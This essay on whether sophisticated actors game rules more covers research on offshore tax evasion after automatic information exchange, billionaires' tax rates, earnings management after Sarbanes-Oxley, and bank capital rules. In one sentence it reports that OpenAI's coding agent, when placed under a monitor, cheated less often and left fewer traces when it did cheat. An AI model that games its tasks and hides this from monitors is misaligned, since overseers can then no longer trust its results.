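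The economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman distribute under-reported income in proportion to the profits people declare, and give none to people who declare losses. Iselin and Reck criticise this method too. They think it overstates the growth of top incomes, because people who report losses often turn out to be hiding a lot of income. In *Income Inequality in the United States* (August 2026), Piketty, Saez and Zucman defended their method, but calculated that the treatment of evasion accounts for only 5 per cent of their disagreement with Auten and Splinter about how much inequality has risen since 1979.

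The most useful estimate of who games more comes from a later paper by Iselin and Reck, *Misreported Income and the Dynamics of Income Inequality*, whose abstract appears on the blog The Unassuming Economist. They conclude that, for pass-through income alone, the share the top 1 per cent misreports is plausibly between 0.3 and 1.0 times the share everyone else misreports. Reck also helped show that audits miss sophisticated evasion, but even on his estimate, rich business owners hide no larger a share of their profits than poorer ones, and perhaps a much smaller share.

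### Legal avoidance by billionaires

Rich people can also often lower their taxes legally. In *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025) matched the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans to the tax returns of those people and their businesses. They calculated total taxes as a percentage of economic income, which includes people's share of the profits of companies they own, whether or not the companies pay those profits out. Between 2018 and 2020 the top 400 paid 24 per cent, the population as a whole paid 30 per cent, and people with the highest labour incomes paid 45 per cent.

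Most of the gap comes from income that never appears on a personal tax return. For the richest 100, taxable personal income was about a third of economic income, compared with two thirds for the population and nearly all of it for top wage earners. Private corporations owned by the top 400 paid out less than a tenth of their profits as dividends. Their pass-through businesses reported overall losses for tax purposes but healthy profits in their accounts.

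Generous depreciation rules can let a profitable business report a loss. Suppose a partnership earns $8 million before equipment costs and buys $10 million of machinery that will last ten years. Ordinary accounts would deduct $1 million a year for the machinery and show a profit of $7 million. If tax law lets the owners deduct the whole cost at once, they report a loss of $2 million.

Whether this is gaming depends on the rule's purpose. Congress allowed such deductions to encourage investment, so an owner who buys machinery because of them is doing what legislators wanted. An owner who keeps profits inside a growing company may also have business reasons for it. The 24 per cent figure measures how lightly the law taxes a certain kind of income, but does not separate people who worked around the law from people who simply own companies.

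Changes over time also suggest that the rules matter. From 2010 to 2017 the top 400 paid about 30 per cent in tax, the same as everyone else. Their rate fell after Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent, and the sophistication of billionaires presumably changed little that year. Differences between countries also depend heavily on the rules. Balkir and colleagues cite estimates below 20 per cent for Dutch billionaires and similar ones for Sweden and Norway, where the very rich can shelter income in personal holding companies. American law has penalized that technique heavily since the 1930s.

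Critics dispute that billionaires pay a low tax rate. In a comment excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025), Splinter argues that *Forbes* often lists as one fortune the wealth of a family that files several tax returns. Matching that fortune to a single return would count all the income but miss some of the tax. After adjusting for this, removing what he regards as double-counted capital income, and adding missing taxes, he finds that the top 400 pay a rate 13 percentage points above the overall rate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also says that the low estimates use flawed methods and that the range of published rates shows how much they depend on researchers' assumptions.

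Balkir and colleagues tested their own variations and got rates between 21.7 and 26.4 per cent. They also assigned all corporate tax to shareholders, which makes billionaires' rates look higher than if workers bore part of it. But their variations all keep the same basic definition of income, which is a large part of what their critics reject.

### Detection bias and the first premise

The American audits allow a rough calculation of how much detection bias could distort a comparison between the top 1 per cent and everyone else:

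measured ratio = true ratio × (detection rate at the top ÷ detection rate below)

Auditors found 2.3 per cent of income missing in the top 1 per cent and, by implication, about 4.4 per cent among everyone else. If they were equally good at finding missing income in both groups, the rich would evade about half as much relative to income. If they were half as good at the top, the two groups would evade about equally, and if they were only a quarter as good, the rich would evade about twice as much. Auditors certainly miss income lower down too, such as a builder's cash payments, so the size of the bias depends on how much worse they do at the top.

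Detection bias is credible here because foreign banks, leaked files and separate company audits provided information that did not come from the random auditors. The case for it is weaker for the largest companies of the richest owners, where the main evidence is participation in two schemes.

The tax evidence therefore gives uneven support to the first premise, that more sophisticated people game more. Rich people use forms of evasion that ordinary audits rarely catch, and nobody in the American dispute seriously denies it. They likely hide a larger share of their income than others do in Scandinavia, but this is uncertain in the United States. American researchers have directly compared richer and less rich owners on pass-through income, and the richer owners appear to hide no larger a share of it. All these studies rank people by income or wealth and do not measure sophistication itself.

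## What wealthy taxpayers did when offshore evasion became riskier

Until the 2010s, a rich person could keep undeclared money in a foreign bank with little risk of discovery, because a tax office that wanted information from a haven had to ask about a particular suspect and justify the suspicion. When governments ended this arrangement, they made it possible to test the popular belief that sophisticated people simply switch to a subtler exploit when a crude one is closed. Economists call this switching substitution. An evader could substitute by hiding her money better, or by declaring it and reducing the tax through legal avoidance.

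The United States moved first with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010, which makes foreign banks report the accounts of American customers. In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, designed a similar system called the Common Reporting Standard, which more than 100 countries have joined. Under this standard, banks send their own tax office the balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds of customers who live abroad every year, and that office passes the details to the customers' home countries (Parrinello 2026, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*).

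In the formula for adopting an exploit, automatic exchange raises q, the chance of detection, for wealth held in foreign bank accounts but not in paintings or London flats.

### Norwegians who came clean

Theory does not settle whether people who stop evading tax will do more legal avoidance. Declaring a hidden fortune can push someone into a higher tax bracket, where legal avoidance saves her more. But a rich evader may already be in the top bracket, and running a secret Swiss account takes different skills from running a holding company. An earlier experiment in Minnesota gave some evidence that people replace evasion with legal avoidance. Slemrod and two co-authors reported in 2001 that when the state warned randomly chosen taxpayers that it would examine their returns closely, high earners who got the warning paid less tax than those who did not.

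Norway provided a better test, because its tax office lets people who confess to hidden money avoid penalties and prosecution if they pay up to ten years of back tax. People caught before they confess can owe a penalty of up to 60 per cent of the evaded tax and, in the worst cases, go to prison. Hardly anyone confessed before 2008, when Norway began signing treaties to exchange information with tax havens. By 2016 about 1,500 people had. Half disclosed more than about $0.5 million, and a tenth disclosed more than $5 million.

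Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues (2022), in *Tax evasion and tax avoidance*, used tax, shareholding and migration records to compare 1,447 Norwegians who had disclosed offshore evasion with others of similar wealth, income and age. The disclosers' reported wealth rose by about 60 per cent, their reported income by 20 to 25 per cent and their tax by about 30 per cent, and these increases lasted for the four years that the researchers tracked. Their tax would not have risen if they had replaced all of their evasion with avoidance.

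Most disclosers also seem to have declared everything. Someone whose reported wealth rises from 100 to 165 had been hiding about 40 per cent of the total (65 out of 165), and Scandinavian customers in the leaked HSBC records kept the same share of their wealth in their secret accounts.

The researchers then looked for legal avoidance. Norwegians can reduce or delay their tax by emigrating, by setting up a holding company that owns their shares and defers tax on the dividends, or by buying housing or unlisted shares, which the wealth tax counts at a fraction of their market value. Emigration barely changed after disclosure, and holdings of housing and unlisted shares fell slightly, if they changed at all. Only the founding of holding companies increased, by about one percentage point in the year before disclosure. Disclosers had been paying about 20 per cent less tax than equally wealthy people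 with similar other income, and afterwards they paid about 5 per cent more.

Alstadsæter and colleagues tested three explanations for why so few people switched to avoidance:

- Avoidance might cost too much to set up for someone with a small hidden account. But people with the largest disclosures did not switch noticeably more than people with small ones.
- Good opportunities might exist only for the very rich. But the wealthiest fifth of disclosers did not avoid more either. They founded slightly more holding companies and reduced their housing and unlisted shares.
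- Disclosers might already have been using every legal trick. But many people at the very top of the distribution were not using them, and the disclosers who had avoided least did not start.

The first result is awkward for a simple fixed-cost model, which predicts that people with the most at stake will switch first.

One result suggests that some disclosers switched to other ways of cutting their taxes. The researchers measured how aggressively disclosers had been cutting their taxes by comparing their taxable wealth with its market value. The most aggressive fifth reported about as much extra wealth as the others but hardly any extra income, and they seemed to hold more housing and unlisted shares. This group has fewer than 300 people, and the rise in unlisted shares could be chance. If the pattern is real, the people most practised at cutting tax were the most likely to find another way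 to do it.

### Who stays out of an amnesty

The Norwegian sample leaves out anyone who moved money to a better hiding place instead of confessing, so the study is much stronger evidence about avoidance after confession than about concealment. Reweighting the sample to match the wealth of the HSBC customers gave similar results, but this corrects only for differences in wealth.

Leenders, Lejour and colleagues (2020), in *Offshore Tax Evasion and Wealth Inequality*, studied a Dutch tax amnesty that nearly 28,000 people joined. Participants' reported wealth rose by about 60 per cent. Their gifts to relatives and the value of their owner-occupied homes also rose modestly, and both can lower a Dutch family's tax. The researchers warned that evaders with more sophisticated arrangements may not have felt threatened enough to come forward.

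Swiss figures fit that warning. Baselgia (2023), in *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information*, estimated that automatic exchange pushed about 107,000 people into Switzerland's amnesty. They disclosed roughly 330,000 francs each, compared with about 640,000 for participants who would have come forward anyway. After exchange began, participants were much more likely to come from lower in the wealth distribution. Some moderately wealthy people confessed to owning foreign property, which the new system did not cover, but Baselgia found no such confessions among the richest tenth. The richest evaders may have mostly confessed already, or the new rules may not have frightened them. Those who did join the amnesty reported about 50 per cent more wealth on average and continued to report it.

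### Households that became rich after the change

Amnesty data also cannot show how many people decided not to start evading. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Global financial transparency and offshore wealth accumulation*, looked for such people in records of bank transfers between Norway and other countries. They treated 2013, when the G20 group of large economies committed to automatic exchange, as the turning point. They counted a household as making a large transfer if it sent more than 100,000 kroner to havens in a year.

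The researchers compared each household with itself as it moved up and down the wealth distribution, so lasting traits such as talent or honesty cannot explain the results. When the same family gets richer, it has more money at stake and better access to private bankers and advisers.

| Norwegian households | 2006–2012 | 2013–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Median household's yearly chance of a large transfer to a haven | 0.012% | 0.016% |
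| Increase in that chance on reaching the top 0.1% | almost 0.4 points | about 0.05 points |
| Increase in the chance of owning a holding company | about 2 points | about 5 points |
| Increase in the chance of a large haven transfer through a holding company | about 0.25 points | about 0.1 points |
| Change in tax paid after a large transfer to a haven | −7% | −1% |
| Change in reported financial wealth after such a transfer | −19% | −1% |

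Being rich raised the chance of a large transfer to a tax haven by about 30 times the median household's rate in the first period, but by only about three times that rate in the second. Transfers to countries that are not tax havens rose equally steeply with wealth in both periods, so Norwegians had not just stopped sending money abroad.

The last two rows show whether people declared the money they sent. Norway taxes its residents on their worldwide wealth, so moving money to Switzerland should not reduce their tax if they declare it. Before 2013, tax bills fell sharply after these transfers, which is consistent with people no longer reporting the money. After later transfers, they barely changed. The later estimate is imprecise, though, and a fall of 5 per cent is still compatible with the data. The difference between the two tax estimates is borderline statistically significant, while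 the evidence for a change in reported financial wealth is stronger.

Far more of the newly rich set up holding companies after 2013. This could mean they were hiding money better, but the chance of sending money to a haven through such a company fell. Alstadsæter and colleagues think the companies have more to do with legally deferring tax than with hiding money. If so, some people who might once have opened a secret account did turn to legal avoidance after all. Other changes in the tax system could also have made the companies more attractive.

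Transfers through companies fell by less than transfers from personal accounts. The effect of wealth on personal transfers shrank by nearly 90%, and its effect on company transfers by about 60%. The transfers that remained were therefore more likely to run through a company. Many of these may be legal, but the change resembles how OpenAI's coding agent behaved under a monitor, cheating less often and leaving fewer traces when it did cheat.

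The study also leaves out money that Norwegians wired directly to the United States, Britain or the United Arab Emirates. Its list of havens reflects which places refused to share information around 2009, so those countries aren't on it, and the researchers excluded them from the comparison group of ordinary destinations too.

### Property, passports and companies

Before FATCA, some Americans evaded tax by sending money to havens and investing it back in American shares as if they were foreigners. *Transparency and Tax Evasion* (De Simone, Lester and Markle, 2020) found that investment from havens in American shares fell by $7.8 billion to $15.3 billion after FATCA, which is consistent with a decline in this practice. It also found signs of a shift into property and art, which FATCA does not cover. According to a summary by the EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, more than six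 times as many Americans gave up their citizenship in 2015 as in 2006, though not all of them did so to escape tax.

The Common Reporting Standard also left out property. In *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022) studied property purchases in England and Wales by foreign companies. They used the Panama Papers and other leaks to identify havens that mainly served customers from countries joining the standard. For 14 years, companies in those havens had bought British property at about the same rate as companies in other havens. After the standard arrived, their purchases rose sharply, by an estimated £16 billion to £19 billion between 2013 and 2016. The researchers could identify the owners in only about 4 per cent of purchases, but those owners came disproportionately from countries covered by the new rules, and many of them lived in Britain.

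Parrinello reports a later estimate that about $45 billion, or 9 per cent of the money that left havens in those years, moved into British property. Some of the rest returned home through tax amnesties, and some went to the United States, which receives information under FATCA but has never joined the Common Reporting Standard.

A rich person can also change which country receives the bank's report. If a resident of Germany buys citizenship from a small island state and tells her bank that she lives there, the bank may send her details to the island. Such passports can cost as little as $100,000. At that price, if declaring the hidden money would mean paying 1 per cent of it in tax each year, the passport would pay for itself within ten years for someone hiding $1 million, but only after a century for someone hiding $100,000. Langenmayr and Zyska (2021), in *Escaping the Exchange of Information*,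 used a formal model to show that high earners would buy citizenship for this purpose, and found that haven bank deposits held from countries selling citizenship rose by about 50 per cent after the sales began. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows who owned the deposits. Langenmayr also points out in KU Eichstätt-Ingolstadt's *Business with golden passports* that many buyers want visa-free travel or an escape route from political trouble.

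Taxpayers can leave money in an offshore bank and hold it through a company. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, analysed leaked records of about 4,500 customers of a bank in the Isle of Man. The bank reported nearly all the wealth that customers held in their own names. But for 81 per cent of the wealth belonging to residents of participating countries, the rules made trust companies, investment advisers and other intermediaries responsible for reporting, rather than the bank, and some of these were closely tied to the customers. The bank probably reported half of the remainder, while loopholes exempted 32 per cent of it, for example when a company counted as an active business instead of a vehicle for holding money. The bank's own reports covered only about a tenth of the total, though the intermediaries may have reported some of the rest.

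Customers who owned companies also reacted sooner. They were about 10 per cent more likely to close their accounts after their country announced an agreement, whereas individuals waited until about three months before a reporting period began. Company owners may have had better advice, or may have needed longer to rearrange their affairs.

Two American tax schemes, micro-captive insurance and syndicated conservation easements, require no secret account. The first relies on deductions for insurance premiums, and the second on deductions for giving up the right to develop land. If the deduction was not disallowed, someone who put $100,000 into an easement and claimed the average deduction of 4.9 times that sum would save about $181,000 in tax at the top federal rate of 37 per cent, for a gain of about $81,000.

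The deduction appears on the tax return, so a foreign bank's report would not help an auditor challenge it. The auditor would have to show that the land was worth less than its appraised value, or that the insurance covered no real risk. The schemes were popular with rich Americans, but that does not show that the buyers had previously hidden money abroad. The schemes' popularity is better evidence that several exploits can exist side by side than that closing one creates another.

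### When people confess and when they hide better

When enforcement tightened, most of the Norwegian evaders whom researchers could follow did not just find sneakier ways to escape tax. That response was more common where the new rules left a similar asset or legal structure uncovered. In Denmark, automatic exchange may have closed as much as 70 per cent of the gap between the tax owed on offshore wealth and the tax paid. Yet the wealth that havens report is still about 40 per cent below estimates of what they hold. Parrinello notes that tax offices could match between 82 and 96 per cent of accounts in individuals' own names to a taxpayer, but that Denmark and Britain could trace the owners of only 60 per cent of the passive companies that banks reported.

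The response also depended on how strictly havens enforced the standard. People brought home up to 73 per cent more money from havens with strict enforcement, but researchers found no response where enforcement was weak.

The penalty for confessing also influences the choice. Norway charged no penalty and received a wave of confessions. Britain charged one, and Bomare and Le Guern Herry found no comparable peak in disclosures there, while many British residents bought property through foreign companies. Norway and Britain differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much, but the Dutch amnesty changed its penalty over time. In 2014, when a zero-penalty offer expired at the end of June, 10,716 people came forward. In 2015, as the penalty rose from 30 to 60 per cent, 1,612 did. Some of the 2014 group probably just confessed earlier than they had planned.

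Extending disclosure rules to the assets people switch to can also work. In 2022 Britain required offshore companies that owned property to name their real owners in a public register. *The End of Londongrad* (2025) found that companies in tax havens then bought less property relative to other foreign companies, even after excluding the havens that Russians favoured. It found no strong evidence that buyers had switched to suspicious British companies.

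Governments plan to close more of the gaps in automatic exchange. By January 2026, 75 countries had committed to sharing information on crypto-assets and 50 to sharing information on property, with the first exchanges due in 2028. Evaders therefore have at least two years' warning. In the Isle of Man, the company owners began closing their accounts as soon as they had any warning.

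## Earnings management before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

In 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress made it riskier for American executives to adjust their accounts to reach a profit target. Offshore tax evaders faced a similar decision several years later, when their own exploit became riskier. The executives still had other ways to reach a target, and accounting researchers have argued ever since about how many of them switched.

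Reported earnings are the profit a company announces each quarter and year, usually quoted per share. They differ from the cash the company took in because they include accruals, which are estimates of money it has not yet received or paid. If a shop sells a sofa on credit in December, the sale counts as December's income even if the customer pays in March. The shop then subtracts an allowance for customers who will never pay, and someone has to choose its size.

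Executives care a lot about whether earnings fall just above or just below certain thresholds. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives. Among those at listed companies, 85 per cent said earnings from the same quarter a year earlier were an important benchmark, 74 per cent named analysts' forecasts, and 65 per cent named reporting any profit at all. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." The main motives for meeting benchmarks were credibility with investors and the share price, and bonuses mattered less. Executives believed that investors expect any well-run company to be able to find an extra cent, and so see a narrow miss as a sign of hidden trouble.

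### Two ways to find a cent

Suppose a company with 100 million shares is about to report a profit of $49 million, or 49 cents a share, when analysts expect 50 cents. Ignoring tax, it needs another $1 million to meet their forecast.

The finance chief could change an accrual. Customers owe the company $200 million, and she had expected 3 per cent of it to go unpaid, at a cost of $6 million. If she lowers that estimate to 2.5 per cent, the cost falls to $5 million and earnings reach 50 cents a share, though no money has moved. If 3 per cent does go unpaid, the company will have to record the other $1 million later and will start the next year a cent a share behind.

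She could instead leave the estimate alone and cancel $1 million of research planned for December. Companies generally deduct research spending from profit immediately, so earnings again reach 50 cents. The company also keeps $1 million in cash. But if the research would have brought in $1.5 million in today's money, the shareholders are $500,000 worse off.

Accounting researchers call the change in the estimate accrual manipulation, and the cancelled research real manipulation because it changes what the business does. Both can be legal. An auditor can ask for evidence that only 2.5 per cent of the debt will go unpaid, but has little basis for objecting to a cancelled project. An outside researcher also can't easily tell whether a project was cut to reach the target or because it was poor.

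### Too many small profits

If many executives do this, more companies should report figures just above the thresholds than chance would produce. In 1997 David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev plotted the annual earnings of American companies, divided by their market value. They found a gap, with many small profits and surprisingly few small losses. They used the size of the gap to estimate that 30 to 44 per cent of companies heading for a small loss managed their earnings to show a profit. They also estimated that 8 to 12 per cent of companies heading for a small fall in profit turned it into a rise. Researchers have since confirmed the gap in several other countries, according to *Disappearance of the zero earnings discontinuity* (2022).

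In 1999, François Degeorge, Jayendu Patel and Richard Zeckhauser found bunching at all three thresholds, with the strongest at zero profit. They did not estimate what share of companies manipulated earnings. They found that companies that had barely cleared a threshold did worse afterwards than comparable companies, which would be expected if some of them had shifted profit from later periods.

Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton objected that researchers' own methods might have created the gap at zero. Suppose one company earns a cent a share and another loses a cent. Investors value the loss-making company less, so its shares cost $2 and the other's cost $10. Dividing by the share price turns the profit into 0.1 per cent and the loss into 0.5 per cent. This moves the loss further from zero than the profit, leaving a gap just below zero that has nothing to do with manipulation. Leaving out companies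 with missing data could have a similar effect if small losses are missing more often than small profits.

Tax could also contribute, because it moves small profits closer to zero but can leave small losses unchanged. At a 35 per cent rate, a company that makes $1 million keeps $650,000, while a company that loses $1 million may get no refund.

Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that Durtschi and Easton's tests had too little statistical power, so their failure to find a gap was poor evidence that none existed. Better evidence came from Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), who found in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared* that the gap vanished soon after the 2002 law and had not returned. If researchers' methods had created the gap, those methods would have had to stop creating it at about the same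 time. Gilliam and colleagues also found that the other proposed explanations accounted for neither the gap nor its disappearance.

### What the law changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 required chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' accounts. If a company had to correct its accounts because of misconduct, these executives could lose bonuses and profits from share sales. The Act also created a board to oversee auditors, limited the non-audit services that auditors could sell to clients, and made companies report on their internal financial controls. Wilson (2006), in *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior*, reasoned that greater legal liability, more independent auditors and a more alert public would make accrual manipulation riskier. These changes did little to stop a finance chief from raising earnings by cancelling research.

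In the formula for adopting an exploit, the Act raised the chance of detection and the penalty for manipulating accruals but barely changed them for the other exploit. In the invented example below, manipulating accruals costs each of three equally skilled executives $20,000 in expected penalties and worry before the Act and $80,000 after it.

| Executive | Value to her of reaching the target | Cost to her of cutting research | Choice before the Act | Choice after the Act |
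|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a healthy company | $100,000 | $50,000 | Accruals | Cuts research |
| At a struggling company | $100,000 | $120,000 | Accruals | Accruals |
| With little at stake | $40,000 | $50,000 | Accruals | Misses the target |

Under the same law, the first executive switches methods, the second doesn't change her behavior, and the third stops gaming. Studies of real data need to estimate how many executives fall into each group.

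### The fall in accruals and the rise in real manipulation

*Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) compared 87,217 annual reports from 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. For each industry and year, it predicted a company's normal accruals from its sales growth and its property and equipment, and treated the rest as the part its managers had chosen. These unexplained accruals were above their long-run trend by 2.7 per cent of company assets in 2000 and 2001, the years of the scandals, and below it by 1.5 per cent from 2002 onwards.

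They measured real manipulation in a similar way, by looking for unusual cash flows, unusually low spending on research, advertising and administration, and unusually high production costs. Production costs matter because a factory can raise its profit by making goods it does not need. Suppose it has $10 million of fixed costs and sells a million units. If it makes only those million units, each carries $10 of the fixed costs. If it makes 1.25 million, each carries only $8. The $2 million assigned to the 250,000 unsold units is recorded as inventory instead of an expense, so this year's profit is $2 million higher.

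After 2002, production costs were above trend by 3.2 per cent of assets, and spending on research, advertising and administration was below trend by 1.1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues then looked at companies that had barely reached a threshold, because these were the most likely to have manipulated earnings.

| Companies that only just… | Unexplained accruals, before the Act | After | Index of real manipulation, before the Act | After |
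|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoided a loss | 7.3% of assets | 5.2% | −0.114 | 0.010 |
| matched last year's profit | 4.8% | 2.9% | −0.103 | 0.004 |
| met analysts' forecasts | 3.2% | 2.4% | −0.087 | −0.034 |

After the Act, accrual manipulation fell and real manipulation rose at every threshold. The accrual figures are easier to trust. Manipulation should raise unexplained production costs and lower unexplained research and advertising spending, but the index of real manipulation adds the two together, so the effects partly cancel out. Companies at these thresholds also scored lower on the index than other companies did, both before and after the Act, which is odd if the index mainly measures attempts to reach a threshold.

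Cohen and colleagues did not attribute the change to the Act alone. The scandals had also made investors, auditors and regulators more watchful, and executives had seen others prosecuted. This uncertainty hardly matters for the scaling argument, because all of these possible causes made manipulating accruals riskier without making executives more skilled.

### Pressure and skill

Several findings suggest that executives gamed earnings more when they stood to gain more. Stock options rose to as much as 45 per cent of top executives' pay in 2001, and companies whose executives held more unvested options had larger unexplained accruals. Once Cohen and colleagues took pay into account, accruals in the scandal years were no longer unusually large. An earlier paper, *Trends in Earnings Management and Informativeness of Earnings Announcements*, found that the increase before the Act occurred mainly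 in poorly performing industries, where managers had the hardest time reaching targets honestly.

Large companies, which can afford the best accountants, had smaller unexplained accruals than small ones. This is only weak evidence that sophisticated companies game the rules less, because small companies' finances fluctuate more and the method can mistake fluctuation for manipulation. But it doesn't support the view that sophisticated companies game the rules more.

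The survey by Graham and colleagues gives executives' own account. They asked what a company might do, within accounting rules, if it seemed likely to miss its target near the end of a quarter:

- 80 per cent would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance.
- 55 per cent would delay a new project even at a small cost to the company's value.
- 40 per cent would book revenue a quarter early if the rules justified either date.
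- 8 per cent would alter accounting assumptions, such as those for bad debts or pensions.

Company size made no difference to willingness to cut spending, at 80.4 per cent for small companies and 80.5 per cent for large ones. Whether the chief executive had an MBA, a rough indicator of financial training, made no significant difference either. But 71 per cent of executives at unprofitable companies would delay a project, compared with 51 per cent at profitable ones.

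Graham and colleagues also asked executives about a project that would return 16 per cent to a company with a 12 per cent cost of capital. On average, executives put the chance that their company would accept it at 80 per cent if earnings would still exactly match analysts' forecasts, but at 59 per cent if accepting it meant missing the forecast by ten cents.

One finance chief said that auditors can second-guess accounting policies but cannot easily challenge ordinary business decisions. So soon after Enron, executives may also have been more willing to admit to cutting research than to changing accounting estimates. A 1990 survey found that managers considered it more ethical to manage earnings through operating decisions than through accounting. In the adoption formula, real manipulation therefore had a lower moral cost than accounting manipulation even before Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley.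 Only about a tenth of the people Graham and colleagues approached answered, so the percentages may not represent executives in general.

Executives were already using real manipulation before 2002. In the 1990s, researchers had published evidence that companies cut research spending and sold assets to reach earnings targets, and cancelling a project takes no special ingenuity. When accrual manipulation became riskier after Sarbanes-Oxley, the same people, with much the same abilities, switched to another method they already knew. This is good evidence that executives change methods under pressure, but poor evidence that gaming increases with ability. Studies that rate managers' ability directly have generally found that more able managers estimate accruals more accurately.

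Skill may still have mattered if the executives who switched were those who best understood what auditors would overlook, a possibility that can't be tested with these data. But that would only explain which executives switched, and the scaling argument would also require evidence that abler executives gamed more before the Act.

### Which companies could switch

Zang (2012), in *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, found that managers choose between the two methods according to their relative costs. She studied 6,680 annual reports between 1987 and 2008 from companies that had barely reached a threshold. A summary by her university, HKUST (2013), describes which companies favored each method.

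Companies were more likely to use real manipulation when regulators were watching their accounts closely, as after Sarbanes-Oxley, or when they had already manipulated accruals in earlier years. A finance chief who lowered her bad-debt estimate last year has less room to lower it again. Companies with short operating cycles, which sell their inventory and collect payment quickly, were also more likely to use real manipulation, probably because they have few unpaid customer bills and little inventory to re-estimate.

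Companies relied more on accruals when they trailed their competitors or were in poor financial health, because giving up research or selling at a discount would hurt them most. They also did so when institutional investors, such as pension funds, watched them closely, since these investors may notice a damaging cut. High tax rates had the same effect, because cancelling research raises taxable profit immediately, while lowering a bad-debt estimate usually doesn't.

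A company's options also depend on its business. Only a manufacturer can overproduce, and a company with no research budget cannot cut one. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 90 per cent of executives at technology companies said they would cut discretionary spending, compared with 79 per cent elsewhere. Even a clever finance chief would have had trouble reaching the target by either method at a struggling company that had used up its accruals and had nothing left to cut.

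Timing also limits the choice. A company has to cut research before the year ends, when it does not yet know its final profit, but it can adjust accruals afterwards, while preparing the accounts. Zang found that managers manipulated accruals more when real manipulation had raised profit by less than they needed, and less when it had raised profit by more. The finance chief who cancelled $1 million of research in December might discover in January that sales had also fallen short by $400,000. It would be too late to cancel anything else, so she would have to make up the $400,000 by changing her accounting estimates.

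Detection bias could therefore have misled a regulator who watched only accruals after 2002, and the manipulation that moved elsewhere may have done more harm than the accrual manipulation it replaced. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) concluded that companies had destroyed more value by trying to hit earnings targets than investors had lost in the high-profile frauds of that period. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* found that the rise in real manipulation lowered companies' value and that investors were slow to notice.

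### Whether the shift has lasted

If every company had simply replaced one method with the other, the gap at zero would have survived, because a company that crosses zero by cutting research spending still reports a small profit, just like one that adjusts its estimates. The gap's disappearance suggests that many executives stopped trying to cross that threshold, like the one with little at stake in the invented example. After Enron, investors also grew more suspicious of companies that only just reached their targets, which made reaching them less valuable. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) extends the question from annual to quarterly earnings.

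Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the work of Cohen and colleagues and extended it beyond 2005. Their results supported many of the original conclusions, but the trends depended on choices such as which companies to include and how to define the measures. Companies were also less likely to use one method in place of the other after the Act, and the paper warned against assuming that the two are substitutes. Li (2017), in *Is there a Trade-Off between Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management?*, concluded that they are complements, meaning companies that use more of one also use more of the other.

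Reza Espahbodi and colleagues (2021) raised a larger challenge in *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, which followed companies from 1996 to 2018. They found that accrual and real manipulation both fell in the first years after the new rules. Real manipulation stayed lower, but accrual manipulation eventually returned to its earlier level.

Five variables explain the disagreement about real manipulation. Espahbodi and colleagues predicted a company's normal behaviour partly from its size, growth, past profitability, future sales and figures from the previous year. When they removed these five, their results resembled the older ones, with real manipulation rising after the Act. A simple model can misclassify an unusual strategy as manipulation, for example when a young software company spends far more on marketing than its rivals. But a model that uses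 last year's figures will classify a company that cuts research every December as normal. Espahbodi and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections may go too far.

The evidence that accrual manipulation fell soon after 2002 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that real manipulation replaced it. If accrual manipulation later returned, that would also fit the explanation that companies do less of it when it is riskier. Espahbodi and colleagues point to research showing that companies stopped copying one another's bad accounting between 2003 and 2005 and began again between 2006 and 2008, possibly because the Act's deterrent effect had faded.

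## Banks, capital rules and complex financial products

From 2007, new rules let some of Germany's largest banks use their own forecasts of which borrowers would default to work out how much capital they needed. This gave the banks a reason to adjust those forecasts.

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at stake. Shareholders lose first when loans go bad, so capital protects depositors and other creditors. The minimum comes from the Basel I, II and III agreements, named after the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators. Each loan or investment has a risk weight, a percentage meant to reflect how risky it is. The bank multiplies each one by its weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and its capital must equal at least a set share of that total.

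Suppose the required share is 8 per cent. A bank that lends $100 at a risk weight of 100 per cent needs $8 of capital. At a weight of 35 per cent it needs $2.80. If the loan earns the bank $1 either way, shareholders make 12.5 per cent on their money at the higher weight and about 36 per cent at the lower one. But if the borrower repays only $95, the bank still has $3 of capital at the higher weight, while at the lower one it has used up its $2.80 and owes its creditors $2.20 more than it has.

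A lower risk weight does no harm if the loan is safer. Regulatory capital arbitrage means cutting the capital requirement without cutting the risk to match. Under Basel I, agreed in 1988, this took no skill because every company loan had a risk weight of 100 per cent. A bank could lend to a risky company at a high interest rate and need no more capital than for a loan of the same size to a safe one.

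### Letting banks estimate their own risk

Basel II tried to fix this by tying the weight to the individual borrower. Banks could keep using standard weights or, with a supervisor's approval, build internal models. In the simpler version of the second option, the bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns this into a risk weight. The weight rises steeply at low default risks and more slowly at higher ones. A bank needs about $5.19 of capital per $100 of unsecured lending to a company with a 0.38 per cent chance of default, and about $6.09 if the chance is 0.54 per cent.

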